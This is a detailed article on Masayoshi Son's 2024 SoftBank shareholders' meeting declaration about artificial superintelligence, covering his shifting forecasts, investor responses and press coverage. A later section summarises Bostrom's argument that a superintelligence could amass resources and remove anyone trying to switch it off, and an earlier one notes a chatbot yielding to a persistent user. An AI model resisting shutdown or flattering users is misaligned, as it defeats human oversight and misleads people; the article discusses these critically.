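# Masayoshi Son's Declaration on Artificial Superintelligence at SoftBank's 2024 Shareholders' Meeting

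## Son's forecasts about machine intelligence before June 2024

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Tokyo-listed holding company that invests in technology businesses. On 21 June 2024 he told shareholders that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. By then he had been forecasting machines more intelligent than people for almost eight years, and the dates and definitions in his forecasts had changed considerably.

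SoftBank began by distributing PC software in Japan, later ran broadband and mobile networks there, and became known among investors for its early stake in the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. By June 2024 its largest asset was Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for $32 billion and listed it on Nasdaq in September 2023. SoftBank Group (2024) put Arm at 55% of the value of its holdings, its venture funds at 25%, and SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms subsidiary, at 9%. The largest of the venture funds is the Vision Fund, which was followed by a second. The Daily Upside describes the first as a $100 billion programme, launched in 2017 with nearly half its backing from Saudi Arabia.

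Son's forecasts repeatedly use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, rather than at a single task such as chess. Some writers require it only to match people, while others require it to surpass them. Reuters (2023), reporting on Son, defined AGI as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in almost all areas". ASI means AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Son attaches numbers to both terms, although neither has an agreed number and there is no unit of intelligence for measuring a system as ten times as intelligent as a person. His forecasts are hard to compare mainly because it is difficult to work out what he is multiplying.

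### Barcelona, 2017

Son gave an early version of the forecast at an Arm conference in 2016, according to Futurism. The better-known version dates from 27 February 2017, when he spoke at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the phone industry's main trade show. He said computers would pass human intelligence within 30 years, or by 2047. He based this partly on his expectation that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than a human brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion (Total Telecom, 2017). Neuroscientists usually estimate about 86 billion, and a neuron does much more than a transistor. Son also joked that the chip in a shoe would one day be smarter than the person wearing it.

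Reports of the speech disagree about how much smarter than people Son expected computers to become. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, put their IQ at 1,000 times the average human's, or 100,000. The other reports put it at 10,000. Fortune (2017), in a separate story on the speech, and Total Telecom both compared that figure with 100 for a human, and The Japan Times (2017) reported that Son expected a single chip to have an IQ of 10,000. The multiple was therefore almost certainly 100, and Pressman's figure looks like a mistake.

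Son repeated his figure of 10,000 for machine IQ that October at an investment conference in Saudi Arabia. *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017) reports that he compared it there with an average of 100 and a genius's 200. The figure doesn't mean much as a measurement, because IQ scores rank people against one another. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, and no test could measure it.

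Son also used the forecast to justify buying Arm, telling the Barcelona audience that he had paid $32 billion for the company because of the coming growth in computing power. He said Arm would deliver about a trillion chips over 20 years for the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects with processors and network connections. Reuters later judged that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, but those about the Internet of Things had not.

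### Losses and withdrawal from public view

For most of the following years, Son was better known for his investments than for his views on AI, and several of those investments went badly. The most notorious was WeWork, an office-rental company. He put many billions of dollars into it before taking it over at a far lower valuation. In 2019 he called the investment a "very harsh lesson".

Then technology shares fell. Fortune (2024) reports that the Vision Fund lost $27 billion in the year to March 2022, a record at the time, and that Son responded by going into what he called "defense" mode. Fortune (2023) put the next year's loss at $32 billion, with five losing quarters in a row. SoftBank reported that the funds' investment losses that year were 5.3 trillion yen, closer to $40 billion. The two figures probably differ because outside investors in the funds bore part of the loss. By March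 2023, the first Vision Fund had turned $89.6 billion of investments into $101 billion over its lifetime, while the second had turned $50.2 billion into $31.9 billion.

On 11 November 2022, Son opened SoftBank's half-year results presentation by announcing that it would be his last for the time being, according to the Japanese transcript, SoftBank Group's *2023年3月期 第2四半期 決算説明会* (2022). Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer, would present the results from then on, and Son would devote himself to Arm. Son denied that he was ill or retiring, and said he would still attend shareholders' meetings. He reasoned that Goto was better suited than he was to a period of defence. Goto then reported that the Vision Funds had lost 4.3 trillion yen in six months, that about two thirds of their holdings had lost value, and that new investment had fallen to $0.3 billion for the quarter, from $14.1 billion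 a year earlier.

In the same short speech, Son said he became interested in machine intelligence as a 19-year-old student in the United States, when he came across a magazine photograph of a microchip small enough to sit on a fingertip. He said he could not stop crying, because humankind had made something that might one day exceed its own intelligence. He presented the move to Arm as a return to that moment. The move also came at a convenient time to leave the results to someone else. In February 2023 he missed an earnings call for the first time on record, as The Japan Times (2023) noted, leaving Goto to face investors alone.

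### The shareholders' meeting of June 2023

Son returned on 20 June 2023 after a seven-month absence and told shareholders of SoftBank Corp. that he was a "heavy user" of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says he is 'heavy user' of ChatGPT* (2023). He explained his absence the next day at the parent company's annual general meeting (AGM).

According to the Japanese transcript, SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), Son had been asking himself since about October 2022 how many years he had left as an entrepreneur and what his life had amounted to. He felt empty, wondered whether it was all right to finish at this level, and wept for days. He decided that he had really wanted to be an "architect" of humanity's future. In *CEO Message*, his English letter to investors that July, Son (2023) writes that the thoughts "left me feeling somewhat empty" but does not mention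 weeping.

The phrase most often attached to this episode, that Son had achieved nothing, comes from the June 2024 meeting, where he said he had used it in his 2023 speech. In the transcript of the 2024 meeting, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), Son also says he cried for two weeks out of frustration with himself. In 2023 he had told shareholders that he wasn't crying from frustration, but because he was moved, excited by his new ideas and impatient about the time remaining. The 2023 account is probably more reliable because it is closer to the event.

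Son said that some people thought he was hiding out of embarrassment at the losses, but that he was in fact extremely busy. In eight months he had come up with 630 inventions, most of them duds by his own estimate, and had five patent firms working for him in parallel. One shareholder asked about management's responsibility for the Vision Fund's results. Son replied that swings of two or three trillion yen were within the margin of error, but conceded that he shouldn't say so. He took all the blame for WeWork, saying that colleagues had warned him repeatedly, that he had egged on its founder, and that the affair was a stain on his life. Another shareholder asked about the money Son owed the company from his personal share in SB Northstar, a SoftBank vehicle for trading listed stocks. He answered that the investment had years left to run and that his own assets more than covered the debt.

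Son described arguing with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, between three and four in the morning about an idea of his that it had called unrealistic. He countered each objection and it raised another, until after a dozen or so rounds it called the idea feasible and wonderful. (English accounts say "several dozen" rounds, but the Japanese word he used means roughly eleven to nineteen.) Son took this as a sign of bottomless reasoning power. The exchange is weak evidence of that, and even weaker evidence that the idea was good, because chatbots tend to agree with users who persist.

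GPT-4's exam results were firmer ground, and Son cited a score in the top 10% on the American bar exam. From there he made two forecasts:

- AI would overtake human beings within ten years. The July letter raised the bar to "the collective intelligence of humans".
- Within several decades, AI would reach at least 10,000 times the sum of all human wisdom. TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* quotes him placing this at the time "when your grandkids are our age".

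Son based the second forecast on Arm, saying that computing power would reach that level if the company's roadmap of chip designs were extended. He did not take shareholders through the calculation, which would also have to show how computing power translates into intelligence, since a chip that performs 10,000 times as many operations does not necessarily reason 10,000 times as well.

When asked about calls to halt AI development, Son said that a superintelligence in the wrong hands could be more frightening than the atomic bomb, and that he favoured regulation. He compared AI to cars, which societies regulated with speed limits and traffic lights, and said that the societies that adopted cars early still grew richer.

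### SoftBank World, October 2023

Son made more specific forecasts on 4 October 2023 at SoftBank World in Tokyo, an event for business customers (SoftBank, 2023). Reuters reported him as saying that AGI would arrive within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined. AP also quoted him as saying that AGI would exceed "the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times in 10 years". According to Reuters, he introduced the term ASI at the event and predicted that ASI would follow in 20 years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000.

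Other outlets reported an earlier date. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, put the tenfold level at 2030, and PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said Son expected AGI by the end of the decade. Ten years is the safer reading because both agencies give it and Son himself, looking back in June 2024, described his public forecast for AGI as "within ten years or so" (translated). Reuters wrongly called this the first time he had offered a timeline. He had named 30 years in 2017 and ten years at the AGM less than four months before.

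Most headlines about the speech came from Son's goldfish comparison, which began as a point about brains. According to a Japanese summary of the talk on the website of Kita City, a Tokyo ward (2024), Son showed a picture of a goldfish and asked whether anybody could teach it the word "abc". He said that intelligence depends on learning and on hardware, meaning the number of neurons, and that the same holds for AI, with chips in place of neurons. In Taylor's account, he then asked the audience, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" and warned that people who avoided AI would fall as far behind its users as apes are behind humans. He called anyone who denied AI's potential a "hallucinator", after "hallucination", the term for a chatbot's false statements.

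Son also said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade, but others believed it too. Taylor's article mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, who joined by video, would say only that he expected AGI in his lifetime.

### How the dates and the meaning of AGI shifted

By the AGM of June 2024 the dates had come much closer, and Son was using "AGI" for something else.

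| Date and venue | Forecast | Compared with | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2017, Mobile World Congress | Computer with an IQ of 10,000 (100 times) | Average person | 30 years (2047) |
| June 2023, AGM | AI overtakes humans | Human beings | 10 years (2033) |
| June 2023, AGM | Superintelligence, at least 10,000 times | Sum of all human wisdom | Several decades |
| Oct 2023, SoftBank World | AGI, 10 times | All humanity combined | 10 years (2033) |
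| Oct 2023, SoftBank World | ASI, 10,000 times | Human intelligence | 20 years (2043) |
| June 2024, AGM | AGI, 1 to 10 times | A human genius | 3 to 5 years (2027–2029) |
| June 2024, AGM | ASI, 10,000 times | A human genius | About 10 years (2034) |

In June 2024, Son said he had brought his date for AGI forward because his previous public forecast had been deliberately modest and he had privately expected AGI sooner. That may be true, but it leaves out a change in his definition. In October 2023, he defined AGI as ten times as intelligent as all eight billion people combined. Eight months later, AGI only had to match one very clever person, or at most be ten times as intelligent. Taken literally, the new definition lowers the standard by a factor of billions, so the forecast date would be earlier even if Son's view of the pace of progress had not changed.

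Son's forecast for the arrival of ASI shortened from 20 years to about ten, though the two forecasts are only loosely comparable. He used the figure of 10,000 from 2017 onwards, but applied it first to IQ points, then to multiples of all human wisdom, and then to multiples of a genius, so it is hard to read as an estimate of anything. His forecasts did clearly move earlier. In 2017 he expected machines to surpass people around 2047, and by 2024 he expected something far beyond people more than a decade before that.

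Son told the June 2024 meeting that he had settled on realizing ASI as SoftBank's mission on 11 June 2023, but had kept this from the public while he worked out whether the company could do it. That was ten days before the 2023 AGM, where he spoke at length about superintelligence but never called it the company's mission. The only evidence for the date is his own statement a year later. If he remembered the date correctly, he had already decided to build what he was predicting at the 2023 AGM and SoftBank World.

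## What Son told shareholders on 21 June 2024

SoftBank Group held its 2024 AGM at the Tokyo Garden Theater. SoftBank Group's *The 44th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2024) lists the formal business as a dividend and the election of nine directors. Son chaired the two-hour meeting. He was hoarse from an allergy and had slept four hours, but he was cheerful. According to SoftBank Group's Japanese transcript, he said he had spent a year on a problem he compared to a complicated set of simultaneous equations, and had solved it at four o'clock that morning. He said he then phoned people in America, who told him he was right, and that he was so pleased he was hardly in the mood for a shareholders' meeting.

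Son returned to the equation twice during his speech. He said it concerned whether SoftBank could bring about ASI, and that he was confident now that he had solved the hardest part. "Please don't ask too much about why," he added (translated). Nobody can check his solution without knowing the equation, so the announcement is evidence of little besides Son's mood. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, an English letter to investors signed the same day, Son (2024) also compares the task to simultaneous equations but doesn't mention having solved them.

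Son spent the first half of the speech on money. He judges SoftBank by its net asset value (NAV), the value of its shareholdings minus its net debt. NAV had risen from 14 trillion yen to 34 trillion in a year, almost entirely because of Arm. He attributed SoftBank's growth over four decades to "evolution", by which he meant developing a business that nobody else has, and "multiplication", selling it as hard as possible. He then applied the word "evolution" to the human species.

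### From human geniuses to ASI

Son showed a 20-second video covering 200,000 years of human history. He said that people had extended their hands, legs, ears and mouths with tools, and that no other animal uses tools. In fact, chimpanzees and some crows use tools and even make them. By "evolution" he therefore meant technological progress, not biological change. He said human geniuses who stimulated one another had driven this progress, and the letter gives Leonardo da Vinci and Albert Einstein as examples.

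The rest of the argument follows from replacing the geniuses:

1. AGI arrives within three to five years and takes over from people as the driver of progress.
2. AGI systems stimulate one another, as geniuses did. Because they are cleverer than people, progress speeds up and doesn't stop.
3. AGI systems spring up all over the place and link together like the neurons of a brain.
4. The result, in about ten years, is ASI.

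The second step is a version of an idea that mathematicians have discussed since the 1960s, that machines better than people at designing machines would set off runaway improvement. It is a serious idea, but Son gave no reason to expect the process to take five to seven years rather than one or fifty. The third step is an analogy. Neurons produce intelligence when evolution wires them together in the right way, but connecting many clever things doesn't reliably make a much cleverer one.

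Son's speech and letter also give different timelines for AGI. In the speech he replaced his cautious public forecast with one of three to five years, while the letter still gives "in less than ten years". The two forecasts are compatible, but investors who read only English received the cautious one on the same day he dropped it in the speech.

Son concluded from this argument that SoftBank's mission was "the evolution of humanity", which it would accomplish by realizing ASI. He conceded that it would be hard to set a bigger goal. He then asked who in the audience knew what ASI was, and estimated that 5% raised their hands. He told them that he was born to realize ASI, and that he now seriously believed this. He was almost inclined to call everything the group had done so far, and would go on doing, a warm-up for this goal.

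### The figure of 10,000

Son defined AGI in several ways within a few minutes. He first described it as AI that exceeds people tenfold in reasoning, wisdom and knowledge of every kind. He then called it "equivalent to humans" (translated), explaining that a genius is ten times the level of an ordinary person, so AGI remains within the human range. He also said AGI would overtake the wisdom of all humankind in under ten years, which is a far higher standard. In the letter he wrote that AGI "will only be as great as any human genius".

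He was clearer about ASI, at least at first. He said it would be 10,000 times as clever as any genius, and stressed that he did not mean 10,000 people's worth of intelligence. That rules out the reading that would be easiest to test, in principle by comparing a system's output with that of 10,000 experts working in parallel. The letter also changes the comparison from "any genius" to "humans" and "human wisdom". If a genius counts as ten ordinary people, this change alone could alter the claim by a factor of ten.

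Son said he had chosen the figure of 10,000 himself. As far as he knew, nobody else had said how many times smarter than humans ASI would be, and he said the figure wasn't even on Wikipedia. A hundred times would do as well, he said, because people would be no match for the machine in either case, but he pictured something like 10,000.

This is a fair point, but it makes the number mostly meaningless. A person who plays chess against the best program loses whether the program is 100 or 10,000 times better. On this account, "10,000 times" means "too far ahead to compete with", which is a reasonable idea but doesn't need a number.

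The number does matter for the forecast, however, because Son attached dates to it. Suppose that it measures something, that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2029, and that ASI follows in 2034. Going from 10 to 10,000 is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings (2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024). Ten doublings in five to seven years means one every six to eight months. Son's other definitions give quite different rates:

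| AGI | ASI | Increase needed | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10,000 times | 1,000-fold | 10 | 6 to 8 months |
| 1 times | 10,000 times | 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 4.5 to 6 months |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10-fold | 3.3 | 18 to 25 months |
| 1 times | 100 times | 100-fold | 6.6 | 9 to 13 months |

The slowest of these rates is about the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, and the fastest is four times quicker. Son said that he didn't mind much whether ASI was 100 or 10,000 times a genius, but the difference is between forecasting something like business as usual and forecasting an explosion. Even the quicker rates are plausible for a technical quantity, since the computing power that developers put into their largest training runs was doubling about every six months at the time. But computing power is an input, and Son was forecasting intelligence,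 which has no unit of measurement.

SoftBank Group's list of questions submitted online includes one from a shareholder who fully agreed with Son's direction but asked him to explain the logic of the 10,000 figure. The shareholder pointed out that computers already calculate more than 10,000 times as fast as people, and that high intelligence may also require a body. Son did not answer this question at the meeting.

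### What ASI would be for, and how SoftBank would build it

Son explained why anybody would want such a machine. His father had died of cancer the year before, and he had wept every day. His mother had suffered a stroke. He said an intelligence 10,000 times greater than ours might have spared people that despair, whereas AGI would merely replace human minds and so solve nothing. He wanted self-driving cars for a similar reason. He considered replacing human drivers too small an aim, but thought cutting accidents to a ten-thousandth of their current level would be worth doing. He also talked about pandemics, earthquakes, the next ice age and an asteroid on course for the Earth. The letter leaves out the ice age and the asteroid.

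Son's grief is clearly sincere, and many people share his hope that better AI will help medicine. But his claim that only ASI would be enough is weak. By his own definition, AGI could be as capable as a genius, and developers could run many copies of it. A million such copies working on cancer would do much more than replace today's researchers. His claim that AGI changes little is also hard to reconcile with his statement that AGI would set off unstoppable progress.

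Son treats his figure of 10,000 as a literal quantity when he applies it to road accidents. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and a ten-thousandth of that is 120. Perhaps machines will reduce deaths that far one day, but a driver 10,000 times as intelligent doesn't have one ten-thousandth as many accidents, because accidents also depend on ice, brakes and pedestrians.

Son's picture of ordinary life after ASI was gentler. He said people once spent whole days fetching water because they needed it, not because they enjoyed the walk. ASI and robots would supply most of what people need. People would still be born crying and die crying, but they could be happy in between. He thought everyone should ask, as the Greek philosophers had, what work, happiness and being human would then mean. He did not say who would own the robots or how people without wages would get what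 the machines produced.

His means were chips, data centres and robots:

- **Chips.** Arm would be at the centre, working with companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel. According to the letter, manufacturers had shipped about 287 billion Arm-based chips by the end of 2023.
- **Data centres.** Son wanted the group to build them all over the world. SoftBank Corp. had already announced one at a former Sharp factory in Japan.
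- **Robots.** ASI would need bodies to manufacture, clean, build and do the shopping. Son showed videos of a humanoid from Boston Dynamics, in which SoftBank had kept a 20% stake, and of a car driven by software from Wayve, a British company that trains its system to drive in unfamiliar towns without detailed maps. SoftBank was Wayve's largest shareholder.

Son said the cost would be enormous, so partners would share it. He gave no total. When a shareholder asked about Izanagi, a reported plan for a new AI chip company, he declined to discuss methods because of the competition but said he would commit to the result.

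Son gave a fuller reply to a shareholder who was worried about global warming. He agreed that electricity could become one of the biggest bottlenecks for AI. He hoped for fusion and renewable energy, and said that cloud companies roughly halved their power consumption when they switched from Intel or AMD processors to Arm. Even if that figure is right, the switch saves power only once. If intelligence grows with computing power, as Son assumed in his reasoning about chips, halving the electricity per calculation allows one of the ten doublings he needs without using more electricity.

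### The investment in OpenAI that didn't happen

Son's plan covered almost everything except the AI itself. He did not say who would build the AGI that was due in three to five years, though a company video shown before his speech mentioned that SoftBank Corp. was developing a Japanese-language model. OpenAI was an obvious candidate, and a shareholder asked why SoftBank had not invested in it early.

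After wondering aloud whether he should answer, Son said that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked one to one about SoftBank investing a trillion yen, or about $6 billion at the June 2024 exchange rate. The talks came before an investment of more than a trillion yen that Microsoft made about a year before the meeting. Son said he had made up his mind and Altman was nearly persuaded, but Altman had to consult colleagues and in the end chose Microsoft's money. Son thought Altman had decided correctly, given Microsoft's technology, capital and sales network.

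Son told the story differently at the 2025 AGM. According to Newsio (2025), he said that Altman had asked him for $10 billion before 2019, and that he could have afforded it because the Vision Fund was doing well. The earlier date fits SoftBank's finances better, because by late 2022 the company had almost stopped making new investments, but the amount is more plausible for the later date, since Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was only $1 billion. Son may have combined two conversations into one.

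SoftBank also turned down at least one chance to invest in OpenAI. Navneet Govil, chief financial officer of the Vision Funds, told Business Insider that the company could have invested in 2023, when OpenAI was worth $30 billion, but that the time wasn't right. It later invested $500 million at a valuation of $157 billion. Altman's preference for Microsoft therefore wasn't the only reason SoftBank missed out, though Son's account could still be true, since it may concern an earlier offer.

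In the same answer, Son said that he had tried to buy Nvidia the month after he bought Arm. He said that over a four-hour dinner in the garden of his California house, he offered Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the money to take the company private, with a larger stake for Huang. This story is better supported, because Huang told it himself on a stage in Tokyo that November and said he regretted refusing, as Fortune (2024) reported. In Huang's version, the money was a loan.

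### Feelings, war and extinction

Son did not discuss the dangers of ASI in his speech. They came up because two shareholders asked about related matters.

One shareholder asked whether ASI could have aspirations of its own. Son thought it could, and called the belief that computers can't feel a human prejudice. He argued that feelings are part of intellectual activity, that dogs and cats have them, and that they arise from neurons connecting and disconnecting. ASI would have far more neurons, so he thought it would almost certainly have feelings and consciousness. He believed that something like feelings had begun to appear in GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and said that Altman had recently told him much the same. He expected that as later models developed, their feelings would mature into aspiration and compassion.

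Whether machines can feel is an open question, and Son is right that one can't settle it by assuming that only living things do. But his example of the dog weakens his claim that more intelligence would improve feelings. If a dog has feelings with far fewer neurons than a person, then feelings don't depend on great intelligence. A machine's emotions might also include unkind ones, such as resentment.

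The other shareholder asked whether ASI could rid the world of war. Son said yes, then addressed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity. He thought this fear was backwards and was more frightened of a few particular people with nuclear weapons. He said ASI would be far wiser, would use its intelligence for the harmony of the planet and people's happiness, and would find ways to protect people from harm.

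This assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system will be benevolent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against that assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Because that skill can serve any end, he proposes the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. His example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Thinking harder wouldn't make it care about people, but it would have reason to acquire computers, energy and raw materials without limit, and to remove anyone who might switch it off.

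Bostrom disputes the idea that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Even if such truths exist, he argues, a system could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in the physical world. Neither philosopher shows that a dangerous ASI is likely, and Bostrom allows that people might deliberately build one that values human welfare. But somebody would have to do that work, and Son did not say in his answer how ASI would come to want to protect people, who would choose its goals, or how anyone would find out beforehand that the attempt had failed.

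Son's comparison with nuclear weapons also wrongly treats dangerous people and dangerous machines as alternatives, when dangerous people might control the machines. He knew this, having warned the 2023 AGM about superintelligence in the wrong hands. In 2024 he did not repeat his support for regulation, although the company video named "responsible AI" as the group's most important sustainability issue.

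Son came closer to addressing the objection in his June 2025 letter, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*. He accepted that AI without empathy "could pose significant risks", but did not believe AI was "that foolish". He was still assuming that intelligence brings empathy, whereas on Bostrom's account a machine can lack empathy without being foolish.

### Advice to a 22-year-old

The last question from the floor came from a 22-year-old man, who asked how young people like him should prepare for ASI. Son told him that medicine was advancing so fast that he might live to about 200. He advised the man to think about what life and happiness are, and to use ASI as fully as he could to make the people around him happy. Son also said that nobody could avoid ASI, so it was better to start using AI now.

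Son expected each person to have several robots and several ASI agents, which would act as mentors, friends and advisers on health or investments. Something like a pair of glasses would let the agents see everything their owner saw, remember every conversation and offer advice unasked. He thought this would be normal by the time the questioner was in his forties, fifties or sixties. The man would turn 40 in about 2042, so Son was allowing society at least eight years to absorb a technology he expected in 2034, a slower pace than he implied in the rest of the speech.

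He also described asking ChatGPT to play three brilliant scientists with different characters and having them debate a problem until they agreed. He found this more entertaining than arguing with his staff.

Son advised the young man to ignore experts who saw limits to AI. He called them half-baked and not quite first-rate, and said they did not understand the subject. He did not name them or address their arguments. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor and one of Japan's best-known AI researchers, was on the stage as a SoftBank director, but nobody asked for his opinion. Son was more polite in the letter, where he granted that "expert opinions may vary".

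## How shareholders and the international press responded

SoftBank's investors were more immediately concerned that the stock market valued the company at far less than its assets than they were about superintelligence. Son told the meeting that SoftBank's net asset value was 34 trillion yen and its market value 14 trillion, although its Arm shares alone were worth 22 trillion. At that price, buyers of SoftBank shares paid about 41 yen for every 100 yen of net assets.

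SoftBank's net asset value (NAV) had risen a little more slowly than Son suggested. He presented the increase from 14 trillion to 34 trillion yen as one year's work, but Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2024 summary* (2026) dates the lower figure to the end of March 2023, nearly 15 months before the meeting. NAV had reached 27.8 trillion yen by the end of March 2024, so about 6 trillion of the gain came in the last twelve weeks. A year later it had fallen to 25.7 trillion yen, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

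One reason for investors to distrust the figure is that SoftBank owned about 90% of Arm, so trading in the remaining tenth set the price of the whole company, and SoftBank could hardly have sold its stake at that price. Investors may also have valued SoftBank's shares at less because, after WeWork, they worried about what Son might do with the money. Son complained at the meeting about talk of a "Masayoshi Son discount" (translated).

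### Elliott's demand

Elliott Management, an American hedge fund that buys stakes in companies and presses them to change, wanted SoftBank to narrow the gap. Bridge and Uranaka's Reuters report on the meeting, *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions*, cited an unnamed source who said Elliott had built a stake of more than $2 billion and called for a $15 billion share buyback.

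The main argument for a buyback was that it would raise the net asset value (NAV) per share. At the market price, a buyback of $15 billion, or about 2.4 trillion yen at the time, would have retired about 17% of SoftBank's shares but used only 7% of its net assets, raising NAV per share by about 12%. The real gain would have been smaller, because buying on that scale pushes up the share price. The buyback would also have used about half of SoftBank's 4.7 trillion yen of available cash, which Son wanted for chips, data centres and robots.

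Son and Elliott also used different measures. In his letter, Son writes that the company's primary objective is to maximize NAV. A buyback lowers total NAV because the company spends cash, but it raises NAV per share, which matters more to shareholders.

Son began his presentation at the meeting by saying shareholders had come to learn whether the stock was cheap and where the company was heading. He ended it by telling them to forget about the stock. He said buybacks and dividends were small matters beside his dream, and even the 20 trillion yen gain was a rounding error.

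One questioner mentioned reports that a large shareholder had demanded a buyback, and asked for higher dividends instead. Son replied that this was small too. He said SoftBank had carried out buybacks of 500 billion and a trillion yen, and shareholders should leave the timing and amount to him. He said he was always ready to do another but might never do so. Bridge and Uranaka reported that he had "no plans" for a buyback, which is firmer than what he said. Later in the meeting he listed a buyback among the things he might do.

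SoftBank Group's *株主総会専用システムを通じて株主さまから事前または株主総会当日の質問締め切りまでに寄せられたご質問等* lists 23 questions and comments that shareholders submitted online. One shareholder opposed the large shareholder's demand as short-termist, proposed raising the dividend by a fifth, and wanted SoftBank to commit in advance to paying shareholders more, as a penalty, whenever its investments missed a target. This was probably more interesting than the question Son answered, which looks like a shortened version without the penalty.

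At least eight of the 23 entries were about the share price, dividends, buybacks or share splits. Another shareholder asked where AI stood on the "hype cycle", a model from the research firm Gartner in which inflated expectations for a new technology give way to disillusionment. This was the most sceptical question about AI on the list, and Son did not take it.

Son also answered a question about taking SoftBank private, which would mean buying out the other shareholders and delisting the company. He said he had considered it several times, when the shares traded about 70% below the company's value, because the price felt like an insult, and that he might consider it again. Bridge and Uranaka wrote that he might do so if the price fell further below the company's true value. In SoftBank Group's transcript, however, he speaks of the shares being far too cheap and gives the existing gap as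 his example.

The mood in the hall was friendly. One shareholder said that seeing Son had brought them to tears, and another worried that he wasn't sleeping enough. A third, who had bought Nvidia shares, asked why Son had sold his. Nobody who spoke from the floor challenged Son's forecast of ASI in ten years.

### The vote on Son's reappointment

Shareholders re-elected Son with 79.22% of the votes, down from 95.93% in 2023. Reuters' *Shareholder support for SoftBank CEO Son's reappointment falls to 79%* (2024) linked the fall to a recommendation to vote against him from Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote.

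ISS was applying its general rule of opposing the top executives of companies whose return on equity (annual profit divided by shareholders' funds) has averaged less than 5% over five years, unless it sees an improvement. SoftBank Group said in its *Supplementary Information on Matters for Approval at the 44th Annual General Meeting* (2024) that it regretted missing the standard, but argued that net asset value (NAV) was the right measure for an investment company.

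SoftBank had a point, because Arm is a subsidiary and a rise in its share price doesn't count as profit in SoftBank's accounts. SoftBank therefore reported a net loss of 228 billion yen for a year in which its NAV doubled. But ISS was looking at five years, which included the Vision Fund's record losses.

Son personally owned about 30% of SoftBank. If he voted for himself, roughly three in ten of the other votes went against him. Elliott held only 2% or 3% of the company, so its votes could have made up only a small part of the opposition.

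The ISS rule doesn't fully explain the votes either. Support for Goto, the chief financial officer, fell from 97.89% to 88.76%, although SoftBank's statement mentions an ISS objection only to Son. Votes against the dividend rose from about 31,000 (SoftBank Group, 2023) to about 750,000, probably because some investors wanted more cash back. Kenneth Siegel received less support than Son, at 68.46%. Siegel's support had been slightly lower the year before, probably because he was the only outside director SoftBank did not class as independent.

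None of this was a verdict on ASI. ISS gave its advice before the speech, and large investors usually vote before a meeting starts.

SoftBank's shares closed down more than 3% that day, according to Newsio's *SoftBank CEO says AI that is 10,000 times smarter than humans* (2024), a repost of a report by the American business channel CNBC. The fall also doesn't clearly show how shareholders saw Son's declaration, because it could have had many causes and SoftBank's shares tended to move with other technology stocks.

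SoftBank announced a buyback in August after all. According to Quartr, it authorised up to 500 billion yen, about a fifth of what Elliott had reportedly asked for. It is unclear whether Elliott's pressure led to the decision.

### Nvidia or superintelligence

Several financial outlets led with Son's regret about selling SoftBank's stake in Nvidia, which had become the world's most valuable company that week. *SoftBank chief rues selling Nvidia stake and missing out on $150bn*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Financial News, opened with his "blunder" in selling the Vision Fund's shares. Bu's *Missed out on a big fish!*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, and Hetzner's (2024) *Imagine selling your Nvidia stake, now worth $160 billion, 5 years ago*, for Fortune, led with the same loss.

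In the transcript, Son uses the phrase "the fish that got away" about his failed attempt to buy all of Nvidia in 2016. Several questions later, he discusses the 2019 sale of a 5% stake in the company, saying he sold it in tears. Financial News mistakenly wrote that he called the sale "the fish that got away". Hetzner, quoting the Journal, put the two remarks together as if both were about the sale.

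Hetzner also wrote that Son, when asked about a $100 billion fund called Izanagi, promised it would be as grand as its name and suggested it was the reason he was put on Earth. The question was about a chip company, not a fund, and Son made no such promise in his answer. His remark about why he was born came from his speech and referred to ASI.

Reuters, CNBC and Forbes led with superintelligence. Forbes' *SoftBank CEO Vows Aggressive AI Push* (2024) described Son "dismissing" SoftBank's earlier investments as a warm-up, although he had said at the same time that the group would continue with them. A Bloomberg photo caption on the CNBC story called Son's remarks his "most grandiose pronouncements" since SoftBank began repairing its finances.

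A week later, Fortune covered the declaration again in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024). The article took one quotation from CNBC and another, "Realizing ASI is my only focus", from the Financial Times. Daniel set the declaration against Son's record of large gains and losses but did not ask whether the forecast was plausible.

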